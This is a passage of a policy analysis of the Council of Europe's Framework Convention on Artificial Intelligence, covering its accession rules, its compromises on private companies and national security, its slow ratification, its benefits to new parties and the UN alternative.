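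Lee Bygrave, another privacy scholar whom Bennett cites, calls this potential a "Strasbourg effect". The phrase plays on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread because other countries want access to the EU market. Bygrave thinks the EU could use its adequacy decisions to promote the simpler Council of Europe treaty. The UN's special rapporteur on privacy gave the idea some support in 2018 by recommending that all UN members be encouraged to ratify Convention 108+.

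The argument about the text is plausible, but it depends heavily on the EU. If the EU gave parties a clear advantage in adequacy decisions, more countries would have a reason to join. So far it has promised only to take accession into account, and no country has joined since these arguments appeared in 2020.

### How well the precedent holds up

Convention 108 has been open to countries worldwide for over forty years, but only eight from outside Europe have joined, compared with 39 for the Budapest Convention. Five of the eight are in Africa, three are in Latin America, and none are in Asia or Oceania. The drafters wrote Article 23, the accession clause, mainly for the non-European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Most awkwardly for Kleijssen's argument, the four such countries that observed the negotiations, including the United States, have all stayed out.

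A treaty can still shape laws in countries that never join it. The explanatory report to Convention 108+ says the original convention influenced legislation "far beyond Europe's shores", and de Terwangne makes a similar claim. Neither says how many countries were influenced, and there are no figures here comparable to the Council of Europe's for states that have used the Budapest Convention as a source.

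The best evidence of Convention 108's influence is indirect. The convention shaped the EU's data protection law, and other countries have an incentive to bring their own laws close to the EU's. The EU's adequacy decision for Brazil shows that a country outside the treaty can meet a standard derived from it.

It is difficult to say how much of the credit belongs to Convention 108. The OECD issued privacy guidelines in 1980, after working closely with the Council of Europe, so similar laws elsewhere may have been influenced by either text. Bennett also acknowledges that EU institutions have done far more to spread detailed interpretations of the rules. The treaty's influence probably extends beyond its members, but much of it has reached the rest of the world through the EU, which had a large market and could make access to European data depend on compliance.

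## How far the AI convention follows the two models

The Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires each party to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. It resembles Convention 108 in substance and the Budapest Convention in its rules for joining, but it offers a new party fewer practical benefits than either.

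### What the drafters copied

Eleven states that are not members of the Council of Europe took part in negotiating the AI treaty. Only four non-member states had helped to draft the Budapest Convention, and the four that attended the talks on Convention 108 were observers. Only the Council of Europe's 46 members could vote in the CAI, the committee that negotiated the AI treaty, but this did not prevent non-members from having influence. Hoxtell, of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), interviewed seven people involved in or close to the process and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations.

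Like Convention 108, the AI convention states principles and leaves each party to put them into its own law. The Council of Europe (2024) text covers human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability. It names no particular technology and defines an "artificial intelligence system" as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which covers a fraud-detection model as well as a chatbot.

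Hoxtell compares this design to the Budapest Convention's. The comparison is only partly right, because the Budapest Convention imposes specific duties and the AI convention imposes few. Convention 108 is the closer model. National laws diverged under it, and Hoxtell expects the same with AI.

In Kleijssen's own example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the treaty would cover the tax authority's algorithm automatically because the authority is a public body. Under Article 14, the state would have to make sure that officials documented the system and that families got enough information to contest a decision and could complain to a competent authority. Article 16 calls for testing before first use "where appropriate". These duties match Kleijssen's complaint that nobody had tested or overseen the Dutch system. However, Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that the state's other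 international obligations require them and they fit its domestic legal system, so a family would still depend heavily on national law.

The drafters also kept the older treaties' way of updating the text. An amendment needs every party's acceptance, as under the Budapest Convention, and the drafters allowed in the preamble for further instruments on specific issues. New rules on AI would therefore probably come in protocols, and governments have been slow to ratify the protocols to both older treaties.

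### Who may sign, and who has to wait

Article 30 opens the treaty for signature to the Council of Europe's members, the non-members that took part in drafting it, and the EU. Any other country needs an invitation under Article 31, which the Committee of Ministers can issue only after the treaty has entered into force and every party has consented. That gives the EU a veto. The United States or Uruguay would also have one if they ratified, as parties outside Europe do under the Budapest Convention.

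Hoxtell describes the treaty as "now open to accession", which is premature. Hoxtell also reports that Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon have expressed interest in becoming observers. If Ghana, for example, wanted to join the treaty, it could not sign, because it did not take part in the drafting. It could accede only once the treaty was in force, all the parties had agreed and the Committee of Ministers had invited it. The treaty would bind Ghana a little over three months after it deposited its instrument of accession.

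Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 states has signed in its own name, so the three must currently come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, Moldova and San Marino would be enough to bring the treaty into force. The Council of Europe can invite Brazil or Ghana to join only once the treaty is in force.

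The AI convention therefore only partly meets the first test of a global treaty, which is whether any state may legally join. The text provides a way for countries everywhere to join, but most cannot use it yet.

### Kleijssen's forecasts

In 2021 Kleijssen hoped for a treaty within two and a half years. In 2022 he said governments had allowed less than two years to negotiate it. The CAI first met in April 2022 and finished the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024.

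His second forecast was right, since the talks took 23 months from the first meeting to the final text. His first was slightly optimistic, because two and a half years from mid-2021 ended around the end of 2023, a few months before the text was ready.

The main negotiation was shorter still. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials slowed the talks in 2022 because the EU was still working on its own AI Act. EU governments gave the Commission a negotiating mandate that November, and serious bargaining began in the spring of 2023. Negotiators finished the text about a year later.

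This is good evidence for Kleijssen's claim that the Council of Europe can draft quickly, even on a broad subject with no parent treaty. However, the pace left civil society groups and companies little time to comment on drafts. Ratification has been slow. The AI convention has been open for signature for 27 months and is not in force, whereas the protocol on foreign terrorist fighters entered into force less than two years after it opened.

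### The price of wide membership

The negotiators had to choose between demanding rules and wide participation. The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany's and France's, put participation first. They gave up little, since the AI Act would bind them whatever the treaty required. Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that the result could be a declaration of principles with little binding force.

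The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for AI that public authorities use, including through contractors. Congress had not settled on a national approach to AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position.

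Article 3 is much closer to what the United States wanted. The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", but it may do this by either applying the treaty's principles or taking "other appropriate measures". The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

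The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. If Norway and Ukraine both ratify, and a bank in each country uses AI to turn down loan applicants, Norway would have to apply the treaty's principles on transparency and discrimination to the Norwegian bank. Ukraine would have to address the risks, but the treaty doesn't specify how.

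Hoxtell's claim that the treaty exempts most private-sector activity is a little too strong, because a party may not ignore the risks from companies. But the treaty sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so a government can choose to do very little.

The United States and the EU reversed positions on national security. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it. They argued that states which respect human rights should not exempt themselves, and that a country such as China could then join only if it accepted limits on its security services. EU governments insisted on keeping control of security matters. They had secured an exemption in the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on the subject.

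The EU position prevailed. A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence. Civil society groups feared that governments would use the exemption to cover abuses. They won a clause stating the understanding that exempt security activities will comply with international law, including human rights law.

The treaty also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society had more success with Article 16, which requires governments to adopt measures for assessing the risks and effects of AI. Civil society representatives could speak in the CAI's full meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

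### Was the compromise worth it?

Defenders of these concessions argue that a stricter treaty would have had fewer signatories. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, argued that AI rules had to be binding but leave countries room to fit them into their own legal systems. The evidence supports him on private companies. US negotiators said that Washington could not sign without that flexibility, and three other G7 members sided with them.

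But the concession may have secured only a signature from the United States, which signed under President Biden. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from December 2025, considers it "highly unlikely" that the Trump administration will ratify, and adds that other countries may follow the United States in staying out. If the United States never joins, the case for the compromise will depend largely on Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which have signed but not yet ratified.

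The same defence is weaker for the national security exemption. That exemption was needed to keep the EU, which has given the treaty its only ratification so far, and not to attract the United States, which had argued against it. The US proposal would also have deliberately made the treaty less open, by setting a condition that some governments would refuse to meet.

### The record so far

The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and seven others signed the convention on the first day. Montenegro signed later in 2024, seven more followed in 2025, and three in the first half of 2026. The last of these was Albania, which became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to a Council of Europe (2026) notice. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and as of October the Dutch Treaty Database listed no other ratification and no date of entry into force.

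A Council of Europe leaflet says the 21 signatories include "all G7 members". Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed for themselves, while France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU. The leaflet also describes the treaty as "a global framework in place", which is misleading because the treaty is not yet in force.

The EU has signed the AI convention, and so have 15 Council of Europe members outside it. Together, these signatures cover 42 of the Council's 46 member states, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Five of the eleven non-members that took part in the talks have also signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African country has signed.

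Convention 108 also started slowly and went on to shape EU law, so the AI convention's slow start does not mean it has failed. However, Convention 108 took 32 years to gain a non-European party, and a wait that long would be discouraging for an AI treaty.

### The three treaties compared

| | Budapest Convention | Convention 108 | Framework Convention on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Outlaw listed acts and help other parties obtain evidence | Put data protection principles into national law | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
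| Which non-members may join | The four that helped draft it could sign; others need an invitation | Those with an invitation | The eleven that took part may sign; others need an invitation, after entry into force |
| What a state gains | Evidence from more than 80 countries, and training | A stronger case for receiving data freely from the EU | Guidance, and a seat in the Conference of the Parties |
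| Follow-up | A committee of the parties, which issues guidance notes | A committee of the parties; Convention 108+ adds reviews | Reports to the Conference of the Parties |
| Parties outside Europe | 39 | 8 | None (five signatories) |

The Conference of the Parties is a regular meeting of the EU and the states bound by the treaty. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies. Each must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The treaty sets up no international monitor, and the parties will decide what the reports must contain. GPPi's brief warns that without credible checks, governments' practice could drift from their promises.

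### What a new party gains

The AI convention offers neither evidence from abroad nor easier data transfers. Hoxtell suggests two main benefits for a party to it.

The first is guidance, which may appeal to countries with little experience of regulating AI. The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. But HUDERIA is available to every state, including those that have not signed the treaty. The treaty also encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with it and to include them in exchanges of information. This is probably good for human rights, but it lets a country have much of the guidance without joining. Hoxtell does not draw this conclusion.

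The other benefit is a seat in the Conference of the Parties, which only parties can have. The Conference must agree its own rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so the first parties will help decide how demanding the reports are. It can also recommend how to interpret the text and propose amendments. Hoxtell thinks that if a few important states ratify, others may follow to gain a say. This is a real incentive, but it is strongest for the earliest parties and depends on which other states have joined. A party outside the Council of Europe also has to help pay for the Conference.

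Neither benefit grows with membership as access to evidence does under the Budapest Convention. If Japan ratifies the AI convention, most of its new duties will concern how it governs AI at home, and Uruguay's government will gain little from them. This comparison is also absent from Hoxtell's report.

The treaty also has no counterpart to the EU's decisions on data transfers. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act to apply the treaty to companies that sell or use AI in its territory. A Uruguayan company that sells an AI system in the EU must therefore follow the Act whether or not Uruguay has joined the treaty.

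The treaty also does little for the economics ministries that worried about competing countries with lighter rules. Each party chooses how to deal with its own companies, so a competing country could join and still regulate its companies lightly.

The EU could make membership more attractive by paying for technical assistance, regional workshops and model laws for countries outside Europe, as GPPi's brief recommends. Training has helped draw poorer countries to the Budapest Convention, so such support might work for AI as well. The Council of Europe may not have the money for it, because Russia's expulsion worsened its budget problems. In 2025 it was unclear whether the HUDERIA training would continue to receive funding.

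### The UN route

China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations, and few countries from Africa, Asia or Latin America did. A UN agreement could include all of them from the start. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

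The next day he told the Security Council that governments should build on two existing UN bodies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes these as a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. He wants common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of verifying their risks. The Council of Europe's treaty instead emphasizes the rights of people whom AI affects, so a country could reasonably support both.

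A year before Guterres's appeal, Hoxtell doubted that the UN would produce meaningful AI regulation soon, because its efforts include governments with such different political systems and values. Hoxtell also pointed to cybercrime, where states that disliked the Budapest Convention's standards pursued a weaker treaty at the UN. But Ghana and Brazil can take part in the UN's discussions now, while the Council of Europe cannot yet invite either to join its treaty.
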